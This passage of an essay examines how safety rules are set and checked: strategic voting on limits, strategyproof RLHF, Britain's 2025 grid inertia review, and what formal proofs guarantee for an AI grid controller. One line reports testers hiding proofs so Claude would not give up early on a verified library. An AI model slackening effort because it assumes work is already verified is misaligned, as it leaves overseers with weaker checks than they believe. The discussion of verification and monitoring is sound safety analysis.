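No design removes this problem completely. A theorem by John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz covers voting methods that can return several winners. Roughly, if any option can win alone, and lying never benefits people who judge a set of winners by its best member or those who judge it by its worst, then one person dictates the result. Ianovski and Kondratev add that a computer can quickly work out whether someone who judges by the worst member could gain by misreporting their ranking under Moulin's veto core.

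*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar trade-off in training AI models on people's comparisons of different behaviours. In the worst case, one person who answers strategically can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, including herself. But a method that gives nobody a reason to lie may achieve only 1/k of the best possible total benefit, where k is the number of people.

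Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise based on medians. If five people want limits of 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours, the mean is 3.6 and the median is 4. If the last person says 24 instead of 5, the mean rises to 7.4 but the median stays at 4. They prove that, under certain assumptions about people's preferences and the available data, their method leaves people little to gain from lying and approaches the best result as more people take part. But the median also stays at 4 if the person who said 2 did so because her battery lasts only two hours. A method based only on the ballots can't distinguish her need from someone else's exaggeration.

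Another reply comes from research on voting by veto, which suggests that equally sophisticated voters can be expected to end up with the same option as sincere ones. This is more reassuring when two companies negotiate than when a company with analysts faces a group of patients. A more practical reply is to ask for evidence. Because the veto cores show which group blocked each option, organisers can ask the factory managers what a four-hour limit would cost them and the patients how long their batteries last.

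### Who wrote the menu

Since veto power is a share of the options, whoever writes the menu decides what that power can block, even if nobody lies. If the menu had stopped at five hours, the 20 could have used the approval-weighted veto core to block every limit above four hours. If it had run to 24 hours in the same six-minute steps, they could not have blocked an 18-hour cut.

Adding options that nobody wants can be just as effective. Suppose someone adds 32 absurd proposals that all 100 people reject and that the 20 rank below everything else. None of these proposals survives, but they still count as options. The 20 now rank only 99 of the 132 options, exactly 75%, above even the ten-hour limit, so they can no longer block any of the original limits.

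An extra option can also help a minority. In Ianovski and Kondratev's example, the 40 can block a only because c is an option. If a and b were the only options, the 40 could block neither, the 60 could block b, and a would win.

Dong and colleagues' definitions also work for a continuous range of options, which stops people from gaining power by adding near-duplicates, but somebody still has to choose where the range ends. Organisers can let each affected group propose additions and deletions, and can remove options that nobody accepts before calculating anyone's veto power. For a danger as clear as a dead battery, it would be better to keep unsafe limits off the ballot.

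### Who has a vote

The 20 people with medical equipment got their veto power from the seats the organisers reserved for them. In a vote of the whole population, at the earlier illustrative rate of one ventilator user in 5,000 people, ventilator users would have a veto power of 0.02%, too little to block even one limit out of 100. Reserving seats therefore protected people with medical equipment more than the veto rule itself did. Even so, 20 seats were too few to block every limit above four hours on the ten-hour menu, which would have taken 38 seats under the approval-weighted veto core.

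Absent people, such as future ventilator users or the patients a kidney panel votes on, have no veto. If others vote on their behalf, somebody has to decide how many seats the absent deserve. Proportional power suits groups that differ mainly in size, but it works much less well for a few people with a great deal to lose. They probably need a fixed right that doesn't depend on the count.

### Choosing the method

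The choice between these methods is also a value judgement. The same 100 sincere ballots can support a four-hour limit or a ten-hour one, depending on the method. Mathematicians can narrow the choice by showing what each principle implies. Dong and colleagues, for example, prove that any method that meets four conditions must block at least as much as the disapproval veto core. One condition is that a cohesive minority in a polarised electorate can block its proportional share of the options. Someone who thinks a bare majority should always prevail can reject that condition without contradiction.

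A panel can't choose a method by vote without already having a method for counting that vote, so law or a regulator usually has to settle the choice. Organisers who choose after seeing the ballots can justify almost any limit between four and ten hours with a respectable method. They should choose beforehand, after showing the panel what result each method gives on invented ballots, including some for cases where a few people could die and most others hardly mind.

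## Reviewing, approving and revising a grid safety rule in Britain

A panel can agree on a limit and on how to count its votes, but somebody with legal authority still has to approve the rule, and change it when the grid or the evidence changes. Britain regularly does this with a numerical safety rule, the policy that sets which sudden failures its grid operator must guard against. People, not AI, run the grid under this policy, but it shows how a safety rule gains approval when its numbers come from a model that few people can check.

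### The power cut of August 2019

Britain's mains electricity has a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second. If a power station fails, the remaining generators cannot meet demand and the frequency falls. The heavy spinning parts of conventional power stations store energy, known as inertia, which slows the fall and gives other sources time to respond. Wind and solar farms connect through electronics and do not supply inertia in this way. If the frequency drops to 48.8 Hz, relays automatically disconnect some customers to stop the grid from collapsing, and they disconnect more if the frequency keeps falling.

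The relays operated on 9 August 2019. According to Bell's (2026) *Review of NESO’s frequency containment provisions*, a brief short circuit on one overhead line made the voltage dip, and two large generating units shut down when they should have kept running. Many small generators also disconnected. The event affected over a million customers and was only the second time the relays had operated since privatisation in 1990.

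NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025) records inertia of 210 gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA.s) that day, well above the minimum of 140. A controller proven never to let inertia fall below the minimum would have met its specification throughout the power cut.

The industry's security standard sets the rules for planning and operating the transmission network. Since 2020 it has required the system operator, now called NESO, to report regularly on which frequency risks it will guard against and what that costs. NESO drafts the report and consults the industry. A panel that oversees the standard then votes on whether to send the report to Ofgem, the energy regulator, which approves it or returns it for more work. Ofgem approved the first report in 2021 within six weeks of receiving it, according to NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report (FRCR)* page. Approval of the 2025 report took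 more than a year.

### The 2025 proposal

NESO wanted to lower the minimum inertia from 120 to 102 GVA.s, which it estimated would save £96m a year. When too few conventional power stations are running to meet the minimum, NESO usually pays more of them to start, which often adds power that nobody needs (NESO, 2026). With a lower minimum, NESO would rely more on batteries, which can deliver their full response to a sudden fall in frequency within about a second.

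The figure of 102 comes from the largest single failure that NESO expects to face, 1.8 gigawatts, and a limit of half a hertz per second on how fast the frequency may fall. The standard formula is:

rate of fall = 50 × lost power ÷ (2 × remaining inertia)

If the grid loses 1.8 gigawatts and has 90 GVA.s of inertia remaining, its frequency changes at 50 × 1.8 ÷ 180, or 0.5 hertz per second. The failed unit would take about 12 GVA.s of inertia with it, so the grid needs 102 GVA.s before the loss. The limit matters because small generators disconnect themselves when the frequency changes too fast, which for most of them now means one hertz per second. NESO calculates that, at 102 GVA.s, it would take a sudden loss of 3.3 gigawatts to reach that rate, and it expects that the disconnections would then black out the country.

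In loose notation, the proposed policy was:

```
after any single unit fails:  49.2 Hz ≤ frequency ≤ 50.5 Hz
at all times:                 inertia ≥ 102 GVA.s
at all times:                 fast battery reserve ≥ usual amount + 200 MW
```

The first line was already policy, and it covers any small generators that disconnect because the frequency changes too fast after the failure. NESO would not have to buy extra protection against rarer events, such as two large units failing at once. The 2019 power cut was one of these rarer events, though NESO's simulations suggest that today's batteries and better settings on small generators would keep a repeat from coming close to triggering automatic disconnection.

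The policy contains no cap on the probability of a power cut. NESO instead calculates what risk remains once the policy is in place. At 102 GVA.s, its estimates are:

| Extra battery reserve | Falls below 49.5 Hz | Falls below 49.2 Hz | Falls below 48.8 Hz (automatic disconnection) | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 a year | 1 in 7 years | 1 in 26 years | £0 |
| 100 MW (existing policy) | 2.56 a year | 1 in 13 years | 1 in 29 years | £1.61m |
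| 200 MW (proposed) | 1.85 a year | 1 in 23 years | 1 in 30 years | £3.23m |
| 300 MW | 0.5 a year | 1 in 28 years | 1 in 31 years | £4.84m |

NESO also estimates that, without the extra reserve, the frequency would rise above 50.5 Hz about once in 79 years. The imaginary grid controller's limit of one forced disconnection in 1,000 years is more than 30 times stricter than the 1-in-30-year risk that remains under the real policy.

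The reserve affects these estimates far more than the inertia does. Without the extra reserve, lowering the minimum inertia from 120 to 102 only changes the estimate for 49.2 Hz from 1 in 7.28 years to 1 in 7.24 years, because NESO buys enough battery response to compensate.

NESO chose 200 MW because the risk of grid frequency falling below 49.2 Hz declines much more slowly beyond that. On its figures, the second 100 MW costs about £50m for each such fall it prevents, and the third would cost about £200m. NESO does not say how much preventing one is worth. Its choice also depends on using the 49.2 Hz threshold. For falls below 49.5 Hz, the usual statutory limit, the third 100 MW would make the biggest difference, cutting them from 1.85 a year to 0.5.

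### Fifteen months of review

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | NESO opens its consultation and receives seven responses |
| 6 May 2025 | The panel votes, with four members in favour and three abstaining |
| 16 May 2025 | NESO submits the report to Ofgem |
| 18 August to 12 September 2025 | Ofgem runs its own consultation and receives 15 responses |
| October 2025 | Keith Bell, a professor of power systems at the University of Strathclyde, begins an independent review for Ofgem |
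| 12 December 2025 | Ofgem returns the report for more detail |
| 5 March 2026 | Ofgem suspends the requirement for a 2026 report |
| 31 March 2026 | NESO submits a supplement |
| 28 May 2026 | Ofgem approves the policy |

NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report (FRCR) 2025 Update to SQSS Panel* (2025) lists the seven respondents: the National HVDC Centre, EDF, Sygensys, SSE Generation, the Scottish transmission company SHETL, the network company Northern Powergrid and one individual, Dr Cullen. None was a consumer organisation, a patients' group or a hospital. On lower inertia, two agreed, two had concerns, one strongly disagreed and two gave no view. Of the last two, one found the subject too complex to judge and the other thought NESO and Ofgem should determine the risk.

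Complexity was also a reason for the panel's abstentions. One member who abstained added that nobody yet knew the lessons of the blackout in Spain and Portugal, which had happened eight days before the vote. Another wanted a fundamental review of the model to give more assurance that its results matched public expectations. Bell was disappointed that a member with engineering knowledge and concerns might abstain instead of voting against, and wondered why anyone without that knowledge was on the panel.

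Ofgem held a second consultation because NESO's had drawn so few responses and the concerns were serious. The consultation page, Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025), invited responses from members of the public as well as companies. Ofgem says about a third of the 15 respondents supported the policy, while Bell counts six in favour and nine against. Regen's *Electricity Storage Network response to Ofgem’s Frequency Risk and Control Report consultation* (2025) sets out the position of one supporter. The network represents the battery industry, which sells the reserve that NESO proposed to buy more of. This commercial interest doesn't make the network's argument wrong, but the households that would lose power in a failure had no comparable reason to follow such a technical debate.

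Public notices alone probably won't change this. Ofgem has a duty to protect consumers' interests, so it could have asked a sample of them a simpler question, such as how much they would pay to make an automatic power cut less likely. Ofgem does not mention doing so in its decisions.

### Disputes about the model

Most of the argument was about whether NESO's estimates were right. The biggest change to them came from new data on how often several large units fail at nearly the same time. After reviewing events from 2019 to 2024, NESO raised its estimate for large failures of this kind from once in 20 years to once in 1.3 years. In 2024, it had estimated the risk of grid frequency falling below 49.2 Hz under that year's policy at 1 in 29 years. With the new data, the same amount of extra reserve gives a risk of about 1 in 13 years. The estimate more than doubled, although NESO points out that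 the grid had not become less secure.

NESO's records imply that the very largest double failures happen about once in 272 years, according to NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026). NESO assumes once in 30 years to be cautious. A failure that large would push the frequency below 48.8 Hz even with the proposed reserve, so the estimate of 1 in 30 years for automatic disconnection seems to come mostly from this assumption and is not a measurement. The caution may be wise, since the relays have operated twice in about 35 years.

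Bell agreed that NESO could lower inertia without undue risk, and thought its general approach was good. But when Ofgem asked whether the estimate of 1 in 23 years was sound, he could not tell from what NESO had published. He also noted that the model treats the whole country as a single point with one frequency. After a real failure, frequency changes at different rates in different places, so relays may disconnect customers in one region and not in another. Such a model can still be useful if its other assumptions are cautious enough to compensate, but NESO had not clearly shown that they were.

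The relays are another uncertainty. When they disconnect a district, they also disconnect its solar panels and other small generators, which makes the shortage worse. The last full review of the relay scheme was in 2001.

NESO had hired the consultancy Accenture to check its work before submission. Accenture used tests NESO had written, and checking the model's code was outside its remit. Bell thought this review added little, because it checked only whether NESO had followed its own process. A proof checker is limited in a similar way, because it doesn't test the assumptions a proof starts from.

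In December, Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025) said the regulator could not form an opinion. It asked for better evidence that the simulations matched reality, more detail on probabilities and assumptions, a review of the market for battery reserve, a new timetable for lowering inertia and an outline of the next report.

NESO's supplement kept the same recommendations and explained them more fully. It explained, for example, that the model assumes every battery responds as slowly as its contract allows and that the frequency is already down to 49.85 Hz when a failure occurs. A second consultancy had rebuilt the simulation with different software and obtained the same results. NESO also compared the model with a real event in March 2025, when three units failed and the grid lost about 1.8 gigawatts. The simulated frequency followed the recorded one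 closely.

This is good evidence about the grid that day, when inertia was 276 GVA.s, but weaker evidence about a grid with 102 GVA.s. Inertia was 172 and 210 GVA.s in the other two events that NESO's 2025 report examined, so the model is least tested at the low inertia that the new policy allows.

The grid's inertia at any moment is also uncertain, because NESO mostly estimates it. Porter (2025), in *Should NESO be Allowed to Lower Its Minimum Inertia Requirement?*, calculates from NESO's published data that inertia was below the required minimum in 15.4% of half-hour periods in 2024. NESO states in its 2025 report that inertia always stayed above the minimum. Porter is a firm critic of NESO's plans, and her figures rest on estimates made after the event, but better measurement could settle the disagreement. A verified controller would face the same problem, because it could keep its estimate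 of inertia above 102 while the real value was lower.

### Disputes about acceptable risk

The security standard requires that large swings in frequency be "infrequent" and that their size and duration be "tolerable", and it leaves the Frequency Risk and Control Report to define these words. Bell could not find clear definitions in the report. NESO calculates how often each threshold will be crossed and what it would cost to make crossings rarer, but its method includes no criterion for which probability is acceptable. Even perfect data on every past failure would not show whether an automatic power cut every 30 years is acceptable.

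The clearest choice of this kind concerned failures of two units at once. NESO estimated that guarding against every such failure in its model would cost an extra £20m a year, about a fifth of what it expected to save by lowering inertia. It rejected this as poor value, and also because it would sometimes need up to three gigawatts of battery reserve, which was much more than the market could supply and might raise prices sharply. The shortage of batteries is a matter of fact, and it may ease as companies build more. Whether the extra protection would then be worth £20m a year is a question for the people who pay the bills and suffer the power cuts.

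NESO measures harm by how far the frequency falls. Automatic disconnection is its worst outcome, but the policy doesn't distinguish between a cut that affects factories for ten minutes and one that stops home ventilators for five hours. Bell thinks frequency is a reasonable measure, and it makes the engineering easier. The policy doesn't cover whom the relays disconnect.

The wording would also cause problems for a verifier. Under normal practice, if the frequency falls below 49.5 Hz, NESO must bring it back above that level within 60 seconds. Bell points out that the 2025 report's recommendations do not state this explicitly. Ofgem treats the 60-second recovery as a statutory requirement, and operators know about it from other documents. But a controller whose specification contained only the recommended policy could leave the grid at 49.3 Hz for an hour and still have a valid proof that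 it met the specification.

Bell recommended that NESO lead a sector-wide discussion about what combination of probability and harm is acceptable. The supplement's plans for the 2027 report describe a clearer division between near-term and emerging risks but do not mention such a discussion.

### The approval

Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) approved all of NESO's proposals. Ofgem was satisfied that it could now judge the effect on consumers, that NESO had met the criteria for balancing cost against risk, and that the supplement explained the assumptions well enough. The panel had raised no objections to the supplement in April.

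Ofgem had complained in December that the report did not use numbers to show why the proposal struck the right balance between cost and risk. On this point, the supplement largely repeats the tables from 2025. The review therefore improved the evidence for the estimates much more than it strengthened the case for accepting the risk.

Ofgem says the extra reserve reduces the risk of frequency falling below 49.2 Hz from 1 in 7.3 years to 1 in 23. But the existing policy already included 100 MW of extra reserve, so on NESO's figures the improvement was from about 1 in 13 years. The December decision had given 1 in 23 as the risk under the existing minimum of 120 GVA.s. If the regulator's own documents give such different figures for the current risk, members of the public will struggle to know what they are comparing a proposal with.

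The most useful result of the review was a more careful introduction. NESO had planned to lower the minimum to 110 GVA.s, wait at least five weeks and then lower it to 102. Under the approved plan, each stage lasts at least ten weeks, which gives every shift team in the control room two separate weeks of experience. Before moving on, NESO must observe at least one major frequency event at low inertia and compare it with the model. It also aims to gather at least 20 half-hour periods of operation in the new range. NESO extends the stage if the evidence falls short, and returns to the previous minimum at once if it sees a significant risk.

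These tests partly make up for the lack of real events at low inertia, although ten hours of operation and one event provide little evidence about a failure expected once in decades. NESO also keeps some discretion, because the plan gives examples of a significant risk, such as notable instability, but sets no numerical threshold at which NESO must turn back.

### Spain's missing voltage control

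The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut off mainland Spain and Portugal and, according to Porter, killed eleven people. She cites it as a reason to keep more inertia on the British grid. But the Spanish government's first official report, as Porter summarises it, gives high voltage as the main cause. The operator had scheduled ten conventional plants that could control voltage that day, and the number that ran was the lowest since the start of the year. Some of those plants did not respond properly, although they were paid to. As the voltage rose, generators disconnected to protect themselves, some of them before it reached the legal threshold. Each disconnection pushed the voltage higher until the grid collapsed.

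A rule about frequency would not have caught this early enough, because the voltage was already out of control when the frequency fell. Automatically disconnecting customers, which is meant to rescue a grid when its frequency falls, may have raised the voltage further. Porter's comparison still holds in part, because a grid with few conventional plants running tends to have less inertia and less traditional voltage control.

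Wind and solar farms can also control voltage through their electronics. In June 2025, after the blackout, Spain's markets regulator was still considering reforms to let them do so. The Spanish change would have added a protection, whereas NESO's lower inertia would replace an existing one with batteries. Delay is much more dangerous in the Spanish case because the grid runs without the new protection until it is approved, even as the mix of power stations changes.

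Britain's Grid Code, which sets technical requirements for companies connected to the network, has no specific limits on short-lived voltage surges. NESO has proposed adding them. Bell wanted the next frequency report to take account of the lessons from Spain and Portugal.

### Working rules for a verified controller

Before a grid company lets a verified AI controller disconnect customers, it should publish every assumption in the world model, with its source and how much the result changes if the assumption is wrong. The list should mark which numbers are measurements and which are deliberately cautious guesses. Such a list for NESO's model would have shown that the chance of automatic disconnection depends heavily on the assumed frequency of 1 in 30 years for the largest double failures. The company should also publish the risk under the current rule, so that people can see what would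 change.

Approval has to cover the world model as well as the formula. Suppose a specification had capped the chance of the grid's frequency falling below 49.2 Hz at 1 in 25 years. The grid would have passed with NESO's 2024 data and failed with its 2025 data, although the rule had not changed. An owner could also make a failing controller pass by choosing more optimistic data. AI might produce a proof for the new data within days, so a regulator needs to decide in advance which changes to the data require its consent.

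The specification should name who can reopen it. In Britain, NESO drafts the policy, and the panel and Ofgem can send it back. NESO has suggested that the panel might in future receive the results instead of approving them, but most respondents to its consultation wanted the panel to keep its oversight. Households can respond to a consultation once it opens. For a controller that chooses whom to cut off, a patients' group should also be able to start a review by showing that an evening could be dangerous even if the controller followed the rule. The regulator would have to answer by a deadline but could reject the request with reasons, so one persistent objector could not keep the rule permanently under review.

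Fixed dates help, as the relay scheme shows. It went a quarter of a century without a full review while small generators spread across the networks it disconnects. But dates can slip. Ofgem suspended the 2026 frequency report because NESO needs about six months to prepare one and was still revising the last, and Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026) set the next deadline at 1 April 2027. A specification therefore also needs triggers that do not depend on the calendar. The numbers in this example are illustrative:

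| Trigger | Who must act | What operates meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| New data raise an estimated risk by a quarter | The operator, within a month | The current rule with extra reserve |
| A real failure goes much worse than the model predicted | The operator and the regulator, at once | The last rule that worked safely |
| A patients' group shows that the rule permits a dangerous evening | The regulator, within 60 days | The current rule, with temporary protection for the people at risk |
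| A grid elsewhere collapses in a way the model leaves out | The regulator, once the causes are known | The current rule, with closer monitoring |
| The review date passes without a new approval | The regulator | The current rule for one more year, then human control |

The last column matters because approval can take a long time. In Britain, the most recently approved policy stays in force until Ofgem approves another, so Ofgem concluded that suspending the 2026 report would have no material effect on risk. This default avoids a period with no rule, and it is reasonable when the proposed change would loosen a protection. But an old rule can turn out to be less safe than people believed when they approved it. During the wait, Britain was operating under a policy whose estimated risk had more than doubled since 2024.

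NESO had also put the lower inertia and the extra battery reserve in the same package. No respondent to its own consultation opposed the reserve, and the additional 100 MW would have cost about £1.6m a year. The dispute over inertia probably delayed the reserve. Separate approvals would have let Ofgem add the reserve in 2025 and take longer to decide on the inertia.

A sensible default for an AI controller would let the operator tighten a rule temporarily without waiting for approval, but require full approval for any loosening. The British standard already allows its operator to tighten security when faults are unusually likely, such as in a severe storm. Temporary tightening works well for battery reserve, where more protection mainly costs money, but less well for deciding whom to disconnect, because sparing one street means cutting off another. A temporary change to who gets disconnected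 should expire after a few weeks unless the regulator confirms it, and the people newly at risk should hear about it before their power goes off.

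## What a proof is worth when the specification is disputed

Suppose a regulator rules that no home with medical equipment may go without power for more than four hours at a time, and the grid company proves that its AI controller will almost certainly meet this limit. One customer relies on a mains-powered oxygen concentrator, and her spare cylinder lasts two hours. She asked for a two-hour limit during the consultation, but the regulator rejected it. The proof is valid, but it allows outages longer than her cylinder lasts, so it is unclear how much safer it makes her.

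### What the guarantee claims

The company's full guarantee is that *if* the grid behaves in a way the world model allows, there is at most a one-in-a-million chance that the controller will leave her home without power for more than four hours at a stretch at any point in the coming year. The guarantee does not cover three-hour cuts or what happens to her during a cut.

Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a weaker guarantee, an estimate that is sure to approach the right answer only as computing time grows. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and count only the top three levels as strong. At level 8, testers know how much they have left untested. At level 9, the verifier gives a reliable upper limit on the chance of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read.

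To see what even a strong guarantee does for the patient, let H be the event that she runs out of oxygen during a power cut this year. Let M mean that the world model is right all year, along with everything else the proof takes for granted, such as the software around the controller and the verifier itself. Let S mean that the controller keeps to the four-hour rule all year. If H happens, then either the model was wrong, or it was right and the controller broke the rule, or both held and she came to harm anyway. These cases don't overlap, so their probabilities add up:

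```
P(H) = P(H and M and not S) + P(H and not M) + P(H and M and S)
```

Dropping H from the first two probabilities can only make them larger:

```
P(H) ≤ P(M and not S) + P(not M) + P(H and M and S)
```

The proof limits the chance of a breach given that the model is right, and therefore also limits P(M and not S). Call this limit δ, the *proved bound*. Let ε be the highest plausible chance that the model is wrong, or *model error*, and let γ be the chance that she comes to harm although the model and the specification both hold, or *uncovered harm*. Then:

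```
P(H) ≤ δ + ε + γ
```

Take a proved bound of one in a million, a model error of one in a thousand and an uncovered harm of one in a hundred. All three are invented, and the model error is generous, since it allows the model to fail only about once in 8.8 million hours. The total is:

```
0.000001 + 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011001
```

This is about 1 in 91. If the engineers made the proof a thousand times stronger, the total would fall to 0.011000001, a reduction of less than one part in 10,000. A better cylinder that halved the uncovered harm would cut the total by 45%.

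The sum may overstate her risk, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. But her risk is at least as high as the uncovered harm, so with these figures it lies between 1% and 1.1%, and no proof of the four-hour rule can bring it below 1%.

### The same proof for the operator and the patient

For the grid company, the harm is a fine for breaking the rule. The rule covers almost all of that harm, so the company's chance of uncovered harm might be one in 100,000, to account for an occasional fine incurred some other way.

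| | Company is fined | Patient runs out of oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Proved bound | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Model error | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Uncovered harm | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.001011 (about 1 in 990) | 0.011001 (about 1 in 91) |

Suppose that without the proof, the best upper limit on the chance of a cut longer than four hours was 2%. The proof lowers both totals by almost two percentage points. This removes 95% of the company's total but only 65% of the patient's, and her remaining risk is still higher than most people would accept from a household appliance.

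A controller proven to follow the rule may change the uncovered harm, which this comparison assumes stays the same. If it has to avoid cuts longer than four hours, it may replace one six-hour cut with several three-hour cuts spread over more streets. The rule permits all of them, but each is long enough to empty her cylinder. If this raises her uncovered harm from 1% to 4%, her risk rises from at most 3.1% to at least 4%, even though the company can announce a valid proof and a much lower risk of breaking the rule.

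She may also understand the uncovered harm better than the company does, since she knows how old the cylinder is and whether her neighbour can drive her to hospital. The company's engineers can estimate the model error better than she can, though outsiders may dispute their figure, as happened with the model behind Britain's frequency rule.

### Where verified systems fail

Records of failures in verified systems suggest that the proved part is usually the most reliable. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found across three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system runs a service on several computers at once and has a machine-checked proof that it does so correctly. The table sorts the bugs by the part of the sum they affect.

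| Location of the bug | Number | Part of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | Proved bound |
| Unverified code that links the protocols to the network and disks | 11 | Model error |
| Verification tools | 3 | Model error |
| Specifications | 2 | Uncovered harm |

The researchers spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for protocol bugs, so finding none in the verified systems is impressive. Protocols like these are notoriously hard to get right. The researchers also sampled 555 bug reports from a single year across four unverified systems and counted 12 protocol bugs, but they warn against comparing totals because the verified systems were small research prototypes.

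Many of the bugs were mundane. A Verdi server was written on the assumption that a client's request would always arrive in one piece, and it threw an error when only part of one arrived. IronFleet came with incompatible libraries that crashed the prover, and its build tool treated the crash as a success. As a result, the tool would pass any program, including one that asserted something false.

One of the two specification bugs was disputed. Networks sometimes deliver the same request twice, and most applications, such as bank transfers, expect a server to act on it only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers confirmed this but said it wasn't a bug. They had known about the gap, and as they understood the property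 they had set out to prove, it did not include acting only once. They added a comment to the code to say so. The proof was sound whichever side was right, but it was worth much less to a programmer who expected it to cover duplicate requests.

People have also disagreed about whether a proof existed at all. In the 1980s a research station of Britain's Ministry of Defence designed VIPER, a microprocessor for uses where a fault could kill someone. A 1988 advertisement claimed it was the first microprocessor on the market with both a formal specification and a proof that the hardware met it. NASA commissioned a review, and Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, found no complete chain of proof from the specification down to the logic gates. Avra Cohn at Cambridge had spent six months on a machine-checked proof of one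 link, with over a million elementary steps, but the designers later changed their approach and no longer used that link. She did not finish her next proof, partly for lack of resources. She had warned people to take great care when calling the design "verified".

Even a finished proof would not have covered some of what made VIPER attractive. The chip was meant to halt if its memory failed to respond in time, but the top-level specification did not represent time and assumed that the memory always responded. The designers knew this but were not confident at the time about extending their method to cover it.

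In May 1991, a defence minister acknowledged to Parliament that "theoreticians" were debating whether VIPER was proved, but said that nobody had found an error in the design and that it had been checked with the best available methods (Hansard, 1991). A lawsuit then under way ended without a ruling. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, concluded that the two sides disagreed fundamentally about what "proof" meant. The minister may well have been right that VIPER was the most carefully checked chip on the market. But a buyer who took the advertisement literally would have thought the bound had been proved, when nobody had finished proving it.

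Newer cases look similar. The company Cryspen had written that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of its cryptographic library, libcrux. Symbolic Software replied with three in its *Cryspen Series* (2026). Two were in the mathematical specification of a method for agreeing on secret keys, and the third was in a proof that the documentation described as complete. This is one side's account of a public quarrel, but a proof checker can't catch errors in a specification.

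*Who Watches the Watchers* describes a test that Claude ran on a verified library for compressed files. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Overnight, Claude ran more than 105 million automated trials and found two bugs, both in parts that the proofs did not cover. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argues that formal code can be sloppy too, contrary to the common assumption that a formal language guarantees quality.

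### Doubts about modelling the world

These were all computer systems, whose surroundings are fairly easy to describe. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone will soon get strong guarantees about the physical world. His best example is NASA's Perseverance mission, where engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software would not fail because of bugs. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%. Like a stronger proof on the grid, it would remove one part of the total risk and leave the rest.

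Dickson's main argument concerns model error. Biology has nothing like a complete set of rules from which to derive a proof, and he thinks that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating the whole body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulation would need data about its starting point, and Google's map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. He also argues that a proof about a DNA synthesiser doesn't show that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, so someone would have to keep inspecting the hardware.

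One commenter called the virus example a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues give the much easier example of a synthesiser that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. That is fair, but they also imagine an AI system that could check any given sequence and verify that its risk of harmful use stays below a set limit, which is much closer to what Dickson attacks.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote that paper, has replied to this kind of criticism by arguing that a world model needn't predict exactly what will happen, as long as reality stays within the range it allows. It might predict only that a temperature will remain below 50 degrees. To show that a virus can't infect people, scientists could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't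 require simulating a body. To address Dickson's worry about hardware, she suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular machine, though she accepts that the hardware must then resist tampering.

She also proposes proofs over short periods, with a monitor that compares the real grid with the model and switches to a simpler, more cautious controller if they diverge. This could help a great deal, because a one-hour proof assumes far less than a one-year proof. A one-in-a-million chance of model error per hour grows to almost 0.9% over a year. But the patient needs power all year, and a chain of 8,760 one-hour proofs has nearly the same total chance of error as one proof for the year. The patient's risk falls only if the monitor notices failures in time and the backup controller can cope with them.

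Ammann would not use the approach to make a chatbot safe. She recommends it for systems that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. Critics complain that advocates talk about well-understood, closed systems when asked whether the idea is feasible, but about powerful AI in the near future when asked why it matters. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes verified software tools but denies that building them can replace other work on AI safety. He considers the DNA proposals far beyond current science.

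The complaint is a serious objection to guaranteed-safe AI as an answer to AI risk in general, but a weaker one for the grid, the sort of system Ammann recommends. A grid model still has to cover the weather, ageing equipment and how people use electricity.

Some critics say the obstacles are fundamental. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that specifying correct behaviour has theoretical as well as practical limits. He reports a proof that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But such results concern the worst case. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro noted that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems that are easy to verify. He also expected AI to prove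 theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026 and "open the floodgates" of safety applications. AI has reached that level, but the proofs that followed have mostly concerned mathematics and software.

These replies do little to help the patient, because they address model error and her main problem is harm that the specification doesn't cover. Ammann says that engineers don't have to specify everything people want, only which states a system must not enter in a particular setting. That makes the task far smaller, and it may be enough when everyone agrees on the limits. The patient and the company agree that long power cuts are unacceptable, but they disagree about whether the limit should be two hours or four.

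### Why write a disputed rule formally at all

An informal rule would have hidden the patient's problem. If the regulator had asked for "reasonable protection for homes with medical equipment", the patient and the company could both have agreed to it and not found out until the first winter how much they disagreed. Because the rule specifies "four hours", she can see immediately that it doesn't protect her.

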